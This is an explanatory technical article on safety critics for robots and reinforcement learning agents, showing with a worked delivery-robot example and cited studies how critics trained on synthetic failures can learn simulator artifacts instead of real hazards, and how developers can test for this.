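# How safety critics trained on synthetic failures learn the generator instead of the hazard

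## What a safety critic is and where its training failures come from

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a state, or an action in that state, is to end in a failure such as a robot's fall, a collision or a dropped object. Engineers use safety critics to halt a machine before it fails and to train controllers that avoid danger. A critic learns from examples of failure, but real ones are scarce, so developers often produce synthetic ones with a generator, such as a simulator or a learned model. Generators leave their own regularities in the data, and a critic that learns those regularities can do well in training but still miss real hazards.

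A reinforcement learning agent is a program that observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the result. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to raise the total reward.

### The update rule

Researchers had attached learned risk estimates to such agents before, but the version that later work builds on comes from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. Their starting point was that anyone can recognise a robot that has fallen, while it is much harder to write down in advance which states lead to a fall. The designer therefore supplies only an indicator, I(s), which equals 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. From this the critic learns Q(s, a), the discounted probability of future failure after action a in state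 s, where "discounted" means that a failure counts for less the further off it is. The rule is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step through the value of the next:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A state that is already a failure has the value 1. Any other state takes γ times the critic's own estimate for the next step, and training repeatedly moves the left side towards the right side. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) describes an all-or-nothing version of the rule as a logical "or", in which a state and action are unsafe if the state is unsafe now or if they lead to an unsafe state later.

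If γ is 0.9 and a fall is certain, the critic's value should be 0.9 one step before the fall, 0.81 two steps before and 0.73 three steps before. The designer sets a threshold, ε, and the policy may not take any action whose value is above it. At ε = 0.2, the critic blocks actions up to fifteen steps before a certain fall. The method of Srinivasan and colleagues samples several candidate actions, discards those above the threshold and picks among the rest. If all are above it, the method takes the candidate with the lowest value.

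All the tests were in simulation. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, an agent with ε set to 0.05 took the long way around, while one with ε set to 0.2 crossed the bridge.

Other safety critics predict slightly different quantities. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) trains its critic on cumulative cost, so that a hard collision can count for more than a light one. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through a short window without a terminal failure. A half-second window worked best.

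In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a recent example on real hardware, Li, Lei and colleagues let a robot arm keep learning in the real world at tasks such as pushing a fragile object without hitting a wall. Their critic uses a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Before each action, the critic uses this model to simulate the policy a few steps ahead and adds up the predicted violations, again with a discount. If the sum exceeds a threshold, a second policy, trained on demonstrations of recovery, takes over. Failures that needed a human to step in fell by 73.1% over the real-world training, and task performance rose by 11.3% on average. When Li and colleagues replaced their critic with a simpler one that follows the 2020 formula, failures rose in all four of their simulated tasks, by 92% in the worst case.

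### Why real failures are scarce

Li and colleagues had to stage the failures their critic learned from. In simulation, they added noise while the policy ran and kept the runs that went wrong, which gave them between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions per task. In the real world, a person steered the robot arm by remote control into failures it would probably encounter on its own.

Researchers use synthetic failures partly because real ones are expensive. A full-size humanoid robot weighs 30 to 80 kg, and one uncontrolled fall can put it out of service, according to *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Many failures also depend on a particular combination of motion, object position and contact, so the rarer kinds seldom occur even over many trials. As a policy improves, it fails less often, and the critic's training data drift towards safe examples. To keep the critic from forgetting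 unsafe examples, Ju and colleagues store them separately and replay them at a fixed rate. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot learning data, reports that most datasets lean heavily towards successful demonstrations and that failed runs are often discarded or only coarsely labelled.

### Four kinds of generator

The oldest substitute is the simulator. Meng and colleagues trained a fall predictor for a humanoid robot on simulated runs in which they provoked falls with shoves, slipping feet, control delays of up to 200 milliseconds, and sensor noise two to ten times the usual level. They used 81,920 runs, including those held back for validation.

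A world model can also serve as a generator, often producing video. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) took the arm motion from a recorded failure, placed it in a scene where the robot had succeeded, and used a world model to generate video of what would follow.

An adversary is a policy trained to choose outside disturbances, such as pushes, that make the agent fail. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, trained a safety critic together with a controller and an adversary that could push a simulated four-legged robot anywhere on its torso, in any direction, with up to 50 newtons.

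The last method, editing, starts from successful runs. *Guardian* (2025), which presents a failure detector for robot arms, splits successful demonstrations into subtasks and automatically derives planning and execution failures from them.

These categories overlap. Oh and colleagues' adversary acts inside a simulator, and FailureGen splices recorded motion much as an editor would. *FailureGen* and *Guardian* also train detectors that recognise a failure, which is easier than predicting one, so their results apply to safety critics only by analogy.

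Synthetic failures can help. Santhosh and colleagues trained one detector on 66 real episodes and another on the same episodes plus 75 generated clips. On a separate real recording session, the first detector caught 28 of 36 failures and raised false alarms on 5 of 41 clean episodes. The second caught 33 failures and raised no false alarms. These numbers are small, and the team checked the generated clips extensively. Reviewers removed close to a tenth of the generated videos as unusable, and the developers labelled each clip by the failure it showed, which in six of the 75 was not the one they had tried to transfer.

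### A delivery robot that must not tip over

Suppose a company builds a delivery robot and wants a safety critic that warns before the robot tips over. The developers have months of logs of the robot driving safely on real pavements. They add thousands of simulated falls to these logs. The simulator reports tilt and wheel speed exactly, without the jitter of real sensors.

The *hazard* is whatever makes the real robot tip, such as a heavy load carried high over a steep kerb. The missing jitter is a *generator artifact*, a regularity that comes from the simulator and is unrelated to tipping. An example's *source* is whether it is real or synthetic and, if synthetic, which generator made it. In this dataset, all the falls come from one source and all the safe runs from another, so smooth readings predict a fall perfectly. Smoothness is therefore a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label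 in training but fails in deployment, where all readings jitter. When the robot leans over a kerb on the street, its readings jitter, so the critic returns a low risk. The result is a *missed hazard*, a real danger that the critic scores as safe.

Two other faults can occur in the same project even if the critic learns no shortcut. A *coverage gap* is a real hazard that the generator never produces. For example, people in the street may lean on the robot's lid, but nobody in the simulation does. A *spurious failure* happens in the generator but would not happen in reality, as when the simulated tyres grip too well and the robot topples in a turn that the real one would skid through.

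These problems need different fixes. Adding realistic jitter to the simulated falls removes the artifact but does not narrow the coverage gap. Adding simulated people who lean on lids narrows the gap, but their falls still come with perfect readings. The source of the safe examples also matters. Meng and colleagues took theirs from the same simulated runs as the falls, labelling the first two thirds of each run safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling. Because both labels come from the same runs, source alone cannot separate them, although other marks of the simulator still might.

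### What an error does in a critic

A safety critic's error at one state can spread to earlier states, because the update rule computes each state's value from the critic's estimate for the next one, a practice called bootstrapping. A classifier's error on one X-ray image doesn't spread this way. Suppose an operator stopped one of the real runs at a kerb, three steps before the robot would have tipped. The correct value there is 0.73, but the readings jitter and the critic returns 0.1. The log contains no fall that could correct this estimate. The update then pulls the value of the state before the kerb towards 0.09 instead of 0.66, and the value of the one before that towards 0.08 instead of 0.59. With the threshold at 0.2, the whole approach to the kerb now counts as safe.

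*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how one-step updates in safety critics for humanoid robots depend heavily on an estimate that is usually poor early in training, and how repeated bootstrapping passes the error along. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) derives a limit on this error for value learning in general. If each update adds an error of at most e, a chain of D updates adds at most D times e. With discounting, the total is also at most ten times e when γ is 0.9, however long the chain.

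Chen and colleagues reduce the dependence on bootstrapping by training on the worst safety signal observed over a stretch of random length, which gave more accurate values than one-step updates. This does not protect against false labels, because a longer stretch carries the effect of a spurious fall further back in a single update. False labels also affect critics trained without bootstrapping. Ju and colleagues label a state unsafe if a failure follows within a given window, so with a window of 25 steps, one spurious fall gives false labels to about 25 earlier states, though the more distant ones carry less weight.

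The second difference from a classifier is that an optimizer uses the critic's output to select actions. The X-ray classifier has no influence on which images it receives, whereas a safety critic influences which actions the agent takes. Srinivasan and colleagues use the critic to block actions and also add a term to the policy's training objective that favours actions with low predicted risk. A prediction can be low because the action is safe or because the critic is wrong. Suppose ten actions each carry a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's errors range from −0.2 to +0.2 and average zero. At a threshold of 0.2, all ten should be blocked, but the ones whose risk the critic underestimates most will pass.

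The same selection can happen inside the critic's own training. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train a critic on a fixed dataset, which requires estimating the hazard of the best available action in each state. They note that searching over all possible actions reaches actions missing from the dataset and leads to hazard values that are too low. They therefore keep to recorded actions and take the higher of two critics' estimates. At deployment, however, unfamiliar actions are hard to avoid. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a critic learns almost entirely from the actions of a cautious policy, which may never grasp the bag in front of it. The critic must then score a task policy that drags the bag along the table. According to *When World Models Lie*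 (2026), a world model's prediction errors can also make a safety filter overconfident in unsafe regions.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their constrained policies stay within the risk threshold, assuming that the critic's estimates are correct and that its training data cover the states and actions the agent meets later. Synthetic failures put both assumptions in doubt, and later experience may not correct the resulting errors. Li and colleagues, for instance, freeze their world model before the real-world phase begins.

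Overcautious errors can persist because the agent does not try actions that the critic wrongly blocks, so it collects no new data showing that they were harmless. Bethell and colleagues found that critics built to overestimate risk rate wide areas of the state space as high-risk, which leaves the policy with little guidance about where the real danger lies.

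## When being synthetic predicts being unsafe

In the delivery robot's dataset, every fall is simulated and every safe run is real, so a run's source predicts its label perfectly. Training reduces the critic's loss, which depends only on how far the critic's predictions are from the labels. Training will therefore favour a clear mark of the source over any imperfect sign of danger, because the source predicts the labels better.

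### A worked example

Suppose each state has two yes-or-no features. One is a hazard cue, such as a steep lean, which appears in 90% of unsafe states and 10% of safe ones. The other is a generator artifact, such as the missing jitter, which appears in 98% of synthetic states and 1% of real ones. Among states with the same label and source, the two features are independent.

The developers could put together their training data in three ways:

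- The *split* dataset has 1,000 real safe states and 1,000 synthetic unsafe states.
- The *patched* dataset adds 1,000 synthetic safe states to the split dataset.
- The *all-synthetic* dataset has 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe states, all from the simulator.

Multiplication gives the expected counts. Of the 1,000 synthetic unsafe states, for example, 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.9 = 882 show both the artifact and the cue. Dividing the unsafe states in a row by the row's total gives the chance that a state with those features is unsafe, which is the best prediction a critic can make.

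| Features present | Synthetic unsafe | Real safe | Synthetic safe | Chance unsafe, split | Chance unsafe, patched | Chance unsafe, all-synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact and cue | 882 | 1 | 98 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 90% |
| Artifact only | 98 | 9 | 882 | 91.6% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Cue only | 18 | 99 | 2 | 15.4% | 15.1% | 90% |
| Neither | 2 | 891 | 18 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10% |

A critic that sorts states into safe and unsafe does best by answering "unsafe" whenever the chance that a state is unsafe is above 50%. On the split dataset, it therefore labels every state with the artifact unsafe and every state without it safe, regardless of the cue. On held-out data of the same mix, this critic catches 98% of the unsafe states and clears 99% of the safe ones, for a score of 98.5%. A critic using only the cue would score 90%. But on the street, only 1% of states show the artifact, so the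 critic that relies on it catches 1% of real hazards.

Adding safe simulated runs does not fix the problem. In the patched dataset, the artifact alone predicts almost nothing, since 980 unsafe states and 990 safe ones have it. But a state without the artifact is almost certainly real, and every real state in the data is safe, so the best critic answers "unsafe" only when the artifact and the cue occur together. It classifies 882 unsafe and 1,901 safe states correctly out of 3,000, or 92.8%, but catches only 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%, of real hazards.

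In the all-synthetic dataset, the artifact is equally common among safe and unsafe states, so it no longer affects the prediction. The best critic instead relies on the cue, a steep lean, and scores 90% on held-out data. It also catches 90% of real hazards if a steep lean is as good a sign of danger on the street as in the simulator. If only 60% of real hazards showed a steep lean, the critic would catch 60%. Even then, the all-synthetic dataset would produce by far the best critic, despite having the lowest held-out score.

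The loss shows why training would settle on the artifact. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, is 0.693 for a critic that always answers 50%. On the split dataset, the cue alone would lower it to 0.325, and the artifact alone to 0.077. Once the critic uses the artifact, learning about leaning as well only lowers the loss from 0.077 to 0.052.

Safety critics usually block actions at a predicted risk well below 50%, which can help them catch real hazards. With the split or patched dataset, a real hazard that shows the cue gets a predicted risk of about 15%. A 20% threshold would miss it, but a 10% threshold would stop it, and the critic would then catch about 90% of real hazards. The lower threshold works only because a few synthetic failures lack the artifact. If the artifact appeared in 99.9% of synthetic states and 0.1% of real ones, the predicted risk on the split dataset would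 fall to 0.9%, and the 10% threshold would no longer help.

Adding real failures to the dataset directly breaks the link between source and label. In the patched dataset, the best critic starts to flag real states that show the cue once the developers add about 94 real failures, fewer than a tenth of the number of synthetic ones. If they had only ten, they could count each one ten times in the loss, but everything the critic learned about real danger would then come from those ten events.

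Some existing safety critics avoid the problem by design. Ju and colleagues, for example, take both safe and unsafe examples from simulated runs, so their data resemble the all-synthetic dataset. Detectors that learn from injected software bugs or edited robot runs are more exposed to the problem, because the edits may occur only in the failing examples.

### How easily a classifier finds the source

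The example assumes that one artifact identifies the source with 98.5% accuracy. Studies of images suggest that this is realistic for a single, familiar generator. In *Premonition*, McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate real photographs from images made by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They trained it on two of three subjects (birds, food and plants) and tested it on the third. The classifier was right 93.1% to 99.2% of the time, so it must have relied on marks that the generator leaves regardless of subject.

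Removing one such mark may not be enough. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, degraded real and generated faces in the same way and then trained new classifiers to tell them apart. On faces shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, the best classifiers still scored 74% to 92%, depending on the generator. Given only the positions of 68 facial landmarks, they scored 75% to 78%. Accuracy approached chance only when the degradation had destroyed most of the content. The generators are older, so current models may leave fainter marks.

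*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 26 image generators from 2025 and 2026. Most of the 15 ready-made detectors performed near chance, and five recognised fewer than 1% of the generated images. The best detector reached 88.5% after training on 12,660 images from the benchmark, half of them real. The 88.5% result is the relevant one for safety critics, because a critic also trains on output from the generator whose marks it might learn.

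If the artifact identified either source with the same 88.5% accuracy and the cue stayed at 90%, the best critic on the split dataset would follow the cue whenever the two disagreed. But the detector behind that figure had to handle 26 generators at once, while most critics handle one or two. Robot data also consist largely of joint angles, speeds and contact forces, which may be easier or harder than images to trace to a simulator.

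The mark can also come from how the data is recorded or processed. Ding and colleagues compressed all their images in the same format and removed the metadata so that file handling would not reveal the source. Noriega Cedeño (2026), in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, put real and synthetic brain scans through identical processing for the same reason. He blacked out the background before resizing, because resizing first would have smeared background brightness into the edge of the brain and left a visible sign of the source. For the delivery robot, a simulator that logs at a different rate from the real sensors would give the critic an equally good shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a study of fake-speech detectors, separates marks of the synthesis process from choices in the data pipeline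 and effects of the recording channel.

### Why more synthetic data cannot remove the link

If the real data contain no failures, the chance that a real state in the training set is a failure stays zero, however many synthetic states the developers add. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves a related result for datasets that contain real examples of every label, but in uneven proportions.

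Their setting has a label Y, a source G (real or synthetic) and a bias group B, which is a property that should not affect the label but is correlated with it in the real data. Suppose the delivery company has real falls after all, 90 in rain and 10 in dry weather, and 10 safe runs in rain and 90 in dry weather. A critic could then mistake rain for the hazard. The usual remedy is to generate more of the rare combinations. Adding 80 synthetic falls in dry weather and 80 synthetic safe runs in rain gives 90 falls and 90 safe runs in each kind of weather, so weather alone no longer predicts a fall.

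Weather and source together still predict falls. In dry weather, all the synthetic runs are falls, but only 10% of the real ones are. In rain, none of the synthetic runs are falls, but 90% of the real ones are. A critic that can recognise the source can therefore keep using its old rule on real runs, that rain predicts a fall, and reverse it for synthetic ones.

Theorem 1 shows that no choice of synthetic data avoids this. It assumes that there are two labels, y and y′, and two bias groups, b and b′, such that b is more common than b′ among real examples labelled y, and b′ is more common than b among those labelled y′. The conclusion is that, for every dataset made by adding synthetic examples,

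P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

The proof is by contradiction. If the label did not depend on weather and source together, real rainy runs would make up the same share of the falls as of the safe runs, and so would real dry runs, so the ratio of real rainy to real dry runs would be the same in both classes. But that ratio is 9 to 1 among the falls and 1 to 9 among the safe runs. Synthetic runs change the size of each class but not these four real counts, so they cannot make the two ratios equal.

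The result assumes that the developers keep all their real data and cannot collect more. Discarding 80 rainy falls and 80 dry safe runs would balance the real data but remove most of it. Giving more weight to the rarer real runs would also help, but this is impossible if a group has no runs, as is often the case for real failures. The theorem also describes only the dataset. The dependence does harm only if the model can tell the sources apart and doing so helps it fit the training data.

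### Training on one source at a time

Qraitem and colleagues address this by training on synthetic and real images in separate stages. They first train a model on synthetic images only, with the same number for every combination of label and bias group, and then continue training on real images only. Source cannot predict the label in either stage because each stage has a single source. The real data are still biased, so the second stage can teach the model the original bias again, but the method also works with existing corrections for that bias.

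They tested it on three image datasets. In CelebA-HQ, the task was to recognise smiling, and the bias group was gender. In UTK-Face, the task was to recognise gender, and the bias group was age. In SpuCo Animals, the task was to recognise the type of dog or bird, and the bias was the background. They dropped images so that the majority group made up 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9% of each class, except in SpuCo Animals, where the lowest share was 95%. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and bias group where the model did worst.

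The two-stage method matched or beat both ways of mixing the sources at every bias ratio, and raised worst-group accuracy by up to 20%. It averaged 70.3% over all datasets and ratios, compared with 52.6% for adding a balanced synthetic set to the real images. Combining that mixture with a correction for known bias groups raised its average to 69.0%.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from blocking the source shortcut. Qraitem and colleagues also reversed the two stages on SpuCo Animals, training on real images first and synthetic ones second. This keeps the sources just as separate, but worst-group accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 72.6% for the usual order. That is about the same as the 59.5% from generating only the missing combinations and mixing them in. They think the reversed version fits the synthetic images too closely. Finishing on real data seems to matter at least as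 much as separating the sources.

Balancing the synthetic images in the first stage also matters. On CelebA-HQ, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% with balanced synthetic images, 69.6% with synthetic images that copied the real bias and 58.9% with no synthetic images. Generating balanced images requires naming the bias group in the prompt. *SAGE* (2026) handles unlabelled groups by clustering image features into sub-labels and generating examples for the sparse regions.

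McDonnell and colleagues report a similar advantage for separate stages. They trained a classifier on new species and foods in ten successive tasks without keeping old photographs. Final accuracy on 200 bird species was 39.1% when they replaced the old photographs with synthetic ones during each task, and 74.7% when they used synthetic birds only for preliminary training. The two approaches also used different learning methods for the later tasks, and only the second learned from real images of every species without mixing in synthetic ones, so the gap reflects more than the source shortcut.

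A safety critic may not be able to use the two-stage remedy, because the second stage needs real examples of both safe and unsafe runs. If every real run is safe, the critic can get a perfect score in that stage by labeling everything safe, and longer training will push it toward doing so. Without real failures, only the synthetic stage remains, which leaves the all-synthetic dataset of the worked example. On SpuCo Animals, worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after the synthetic stage alone and 72.6% after both stages, so a cue learned from synthetic data did not transfer fully.

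### The cost of artifacts without the shortcut

Artifacts can also do harm when they are equally common in every class. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) measured this harm separately in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They first compared adapting an image model to a new task using images generated by Stable Diffusion with doing so using real images from Stable Diffusion's training data. For recognising types of aircraft, 139,000 synthetic images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of real images raised it to 82.7%.

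Synthetic images differ from real ones in their fine texture and in what they show. Many generated aircraft had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. To separate the two effects, the team added random noise to the real images and had Stable Diffusion remove it. With moderate noise, the result shows the same aircraft with the correct engines but has the generator's texture. More noise produces stronger artifacts.

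On the aircraft task, adding any amount of artifact lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday categories, accuracy hardly changed until the noise reached half its maximum strength. Training on aircraft images treated at that strength still produced much better accuracy than training on fully synthetic ones, so content errors also explained part of the gap. Above that strength, the procedure began to damage the engines and wheels, so the effects of artifacts and content errors could no longer be separated.

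The treatment covered every class alike, so the artifact could not predict the label. These results therefore show the harm from poorer images alone, and the source shortcut would add to it. They also suggest that artifacts matter more when the task depends on fine detail. Detecting a slight slip of the wheel is more like the aircraft task than like telling a cat from a flute.

### Removing the source from the features

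Another remedy trains on both sources together but removes the features that distinguish them. In the split dataset, this leaves the critic unable to detect danger, because source and label match exactly and removing all information about one removes all information about the other. The method needs examples from both sources that share a label.

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) shows how this can work and provides the most direct measurement of the source shortcut in images. A classifier learned 100 categories in ten stages. At each stage, it had real images of the ten newest categories and only synthetic images of the older ones, so every real training image belonged to a new category. The classifier still told the categories within each group of ten apart well. But when it had to choose among all the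 categories, it assigned most real images of old categories to the newest group. Its average accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 70.5% for a model trained on real images of all the categories together.

The remedy, called DREAM, also generates synthetic images of the new categories. It then has both real and synthetic images of the same categories, so any consistent difference between them should come from whether an image is real or synthetic. DREAM subtracts the average difference, finds the main directions in which the two sets of features still differ, and shrinks all features along those directions. This alone raised accuracy to 67.7%, and a further step that pulls synthetic features towards real ones raised it to 69.7%. The synthetic images of old categories therefore already contained most of the necessary information.

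The best setting shrank the features by 80% along five directions. Completely removing those directions lowered accuracy to 56.9%, presumably because they also carried information about the categories. Using two generators for different categories, without DREAM, gave 39.2% on average, only slightly better than the 33.0% from a single generator. The two generators leave different artifacts, but a classifier can still treat everything synthetic as old.

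Safe states could serve as the new categories for a safety critic, since developers can both record them on the street and simulate them. The method would then assume that the simulator introduces the same artifacts in safe runs as in falls. This is plausible for missing sensor jitter, but less so for errors in how the simulator handles collisions, which hardly show while the robot is driving normally.

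In a related reinforcement learning technique, adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's. The discriminator can succeed by using irrelevant differences between the two sets of recordings. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) therefore selects observations that differ only in irrelevant features, such as the first frames of each recording, and trains the discriminator not to distinguish them. The delivery company could do the same with the opening seconds of real and simulated runs, long before any fall begins. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead assumes training data from several settings and looks for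 features that stay predictive across them. This would not help with the split dataset, because neither setting contains both labels.

No published study seems to have isolated the source shortcut in a reinforcement learning safety critic. That would require varying how strongly source predicts the label while keeping the hazards the same, then testing on real failures. In the closest work, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a reward model learned about unsafe states entirely from synthetic trajectories and then recognised all the unsafe states in a simple navigation task. All its training examples were synthetic, so source could not have predicted the label. The case for the shortcut in safety critics therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on evidence from image classifiers, whose training also favours such shortcuts but which do not bootstrap or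 choose actions.

### Telling artifact learning from a coverage gap

A critic that has learned an artifact can look identical to one with a coverage gap, because both score well on held-out data and miss real failures. High scores on synthetic failures are weak evidence that a critic will catch real ones anyway. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), image classifiers recognised synthetic examples more often than matched real ones. Since the two faults have different remedies, developers need tests that distinguish them. The table shows what the best critic from each dataset in the worked example would do.

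| Measurement | Split | Patched | All-synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real safe states flagged | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| The same states with the artifact added | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Synthetic failures caught | 98% | 88% | 90% |
| The same failures with the artifact removed | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Accuracy from the artifact alone | 98.5% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Accuracy from always giving the commoner answer | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |

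The developers train a **source classifier**, a separate model that tells real states from synthetic ones. They use only safe states, because if they included falls, the classifier could succeed by recognising danger. Accuracy near 50% suggests that the critic has little to exploit, but only if the classifier had a fair chance to learn. Noriega Cedeño asked GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, to pick out synthetic scans, and it was right 57.7% of the time on the images it could judge. Ding and colleagues' ready-made detectors also gave reassuring results until they were trained on the right generators. High accuracy shows only that the shortcut is available. A coverage gap can also produce high accuracy. For example, if real pavements have kerbs and simulated ones do not, the classifier can use kerbs to identify the source.

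An **artifact-only baseline** predicts safety from inputs that contain no information about the hazard, such as the fine jitter left after subtracting the robot's motion. On the split dataset, this baseline would score 98.5%, the same as the full critic, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. On the patched dataset, it would do no better than always answering "safe", even though the best critic misses 99% of real hazards. A poor baseline score does not rule out a shortcut, because the artifact may matter only in combination with the cue.

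**Adding the artifact to real safe states.** The developers smooth the readings from ordinary street runs, which adds the artifact without changing the danger, and count the alarms. Alarms rise from 1% to 100% for the split critic and from 0.1% to 10% for the patched one, and stay the same for a critic that follows the cue. For images, the method of Geng and colleagues could add a generator's texture, as long as someone checks that the content stays the same. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a more controlled design. It adds noise or a small square to medical images, ties the mark to the diagnosis in training and spreads it evenly across diagnoses in testing. A team could similarly add a known artifact to its own synthetic failures, to find out how closely the artifact can be tied to the failure label before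 the critic starts relying on it.

**Removing the artifact from synthetic failures.** The developers add recorded street jitter to the simulated falls. If the critic no longer recognises them, it was relying on the smoothness. A critic whose only flaw is a coverage gap still catches the falls that its generator can produce. Passing this test shows only that the critic doesn't rely on this one artifact. Rafi and colleagues' results suggest that retraining on the corrected falls can lead the new critic to rely on a different artifact, so the developers have to repeat the test after each round of training.

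**Changing the generator.** A critic that relies on one simulator's artifacts will probably miss falls from another simulator. But the second simulator may also produce different kinds of fall, which the critic could miss because its training data didn't cover them. Replaying the same scenarios in both simulators, with the same load, kerb and speed, removes most of this ambiguity.

Measuring a coverage gap directly requires real examples. Noriega Cedeño measured recall, the share of real images that closely resemble something the generator can produce. Recall was below 9% for all twelve of his generators, although many of their images looked convincing. This was partly because he chose each generator version first by its overall similarity to the real scans, which can favour versions with less variety.

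The real examples for a safety critic have to be failures, so someone must stage a few. The developers can then sort these falls by whether the simulator produces that kind. If the problem is a coverage gap, the critic's misses are mostly falls of kinds the simulator lacks, such as those involving people leaning on the lid, and simulating those kinds should reduce the misses. If the critic has learned an artifact of the simulator, it also misses real falls of the kinds it saw thousands of times in training.

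## Failures made by editing successful runs and correct programs

Developers can make a failure by changing one element of a good example, such as a position in a robot's motion, a word in its instruction or a variable in a correct program. The good example and its damaged copy come from the same source, so the source no longer predicts the label. However, the presence of an edit does predict it, because every failure contains an edit and almost no good example does. A detector can therefore learn the traces of editing instead of the signs of failure.

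None of the systems in this section is a safety critic, so their results apply to critics only by analogy.

### Three edits and the traces they can leave

*Guardian* fine-tunes a vision-language model to judge whether a robot arm has completed a step, given the instruction and images from before and after the action. The model also checks written plans before the arm moves. Its training set has about 31,000 examples, roughly half of them failures. The developers used three main kinds of edit to create the execution failures. The shortcuts suggested below are inferences from how those edits work, and the developers did not test for them.

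The failures in RLBench, a robot-arm simulator, came from changing the robot's action at one randomly chosen step. The gripper stayed open, missed the object, went to the wrong object or left the right object in the wrong place. The simulator then produced the resulting images, so the outcome obeys the simulator's physics. But all the simulated successes follow scripts, which probably leave the arm in a narrow range of final positions. A changed motion may end outside that range, so the detector could learn to judge by the arm's position instead of by what happened to the object.

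For BridgeDataV2, a collection of real robot recordings, the developers kept the images and changed the instructions. A recording of an arm putting a spoon in a pot might come with an instruction to put it behind the pot. The label can't be predicted from the images alone, since the same images also appear with the correct instruction. It might be predictable from the text, because a language model or a word-swapping rule writes the false instructions, and some may be odd requests that no person would make. Training a model on the instructions alone would measure how well the wording predicts the label.

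*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by taking each false instruction from another recording of the same type of task, so "lift the blue block" occurs with both labels. But if the recordings come from different rooms, the borrowed instruction may name an object that is not in view.

The third edit replaces the image from after the action with the one from before it, to simulate a robot that made no progress. A completed step always changes something, so successful examples never contain two identical images. After a real failed attempt, the arm has usually moved a little and the camera noise is different. A detector that learned to treat identical pixels as failure would recognise the edited examples but miss the real failure.

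*Guardian* reports that the detector caught 96% of no-progress failures, its best result for any execution failure, compared with 61% of failures where the right object ended up in the wrong state or place. Checking for identical pixels would produce this pattern, but an unchanged scene is also easy to recognise without that shortcut. Replacing the second image with a different frame from before the arm moved would help to separate these explanations, because the pixels would change while the scene stayed the same.

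The developers also reversed successful recordings, so that opening a drawer became closing it, which gave them about 20% more successful demonstrations. Because these successes are edited too, editing in general is less strongly linked to failure, but the duplicated image still occurs only in failures.

They also considered using an image editor to paint failed outcomes into the real recordings, but decided against it because current models don't reliably follow physics. A cup that changed shape or floated above the table would have been another trace found only in failures. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) favours world models because simulated failures often lack visual realism, but it explicitly checks that what the world model generates is valid, much as Santhosh and colleagues filtered their clips.

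*Guardian* leaves its real training images unedited, and none of them was chosen to show a botched grasp or a dropped object, so the detector has to learn what those failures look like from the simulator.

### Combining simulated and real examples

*Guardian* compares the accuracy of the same model after training on each source alone and on both. The first two test sets below contain edited examples like those used in training. RoboFail consists of failures that people staged on a real arm, UR5-Fail comes mainly from runs of a controller on a real arm, and RoboVQA has recordings of a robot and of people doing similar tasks.

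| Training data | RLBench (simulated) | BridgeDataV2 (real) | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated only | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Real only | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on simulated failures alone raised accuracy on simulated tests by 17 points but lowered it on RoboVQA by 9. A developer who looked only at the simulated tests would have thought the detector much improved. Training on the real recordings alone also lowered accuracy on UR5-Fail, by 5 points. Training on both sources gave the best result on every test.

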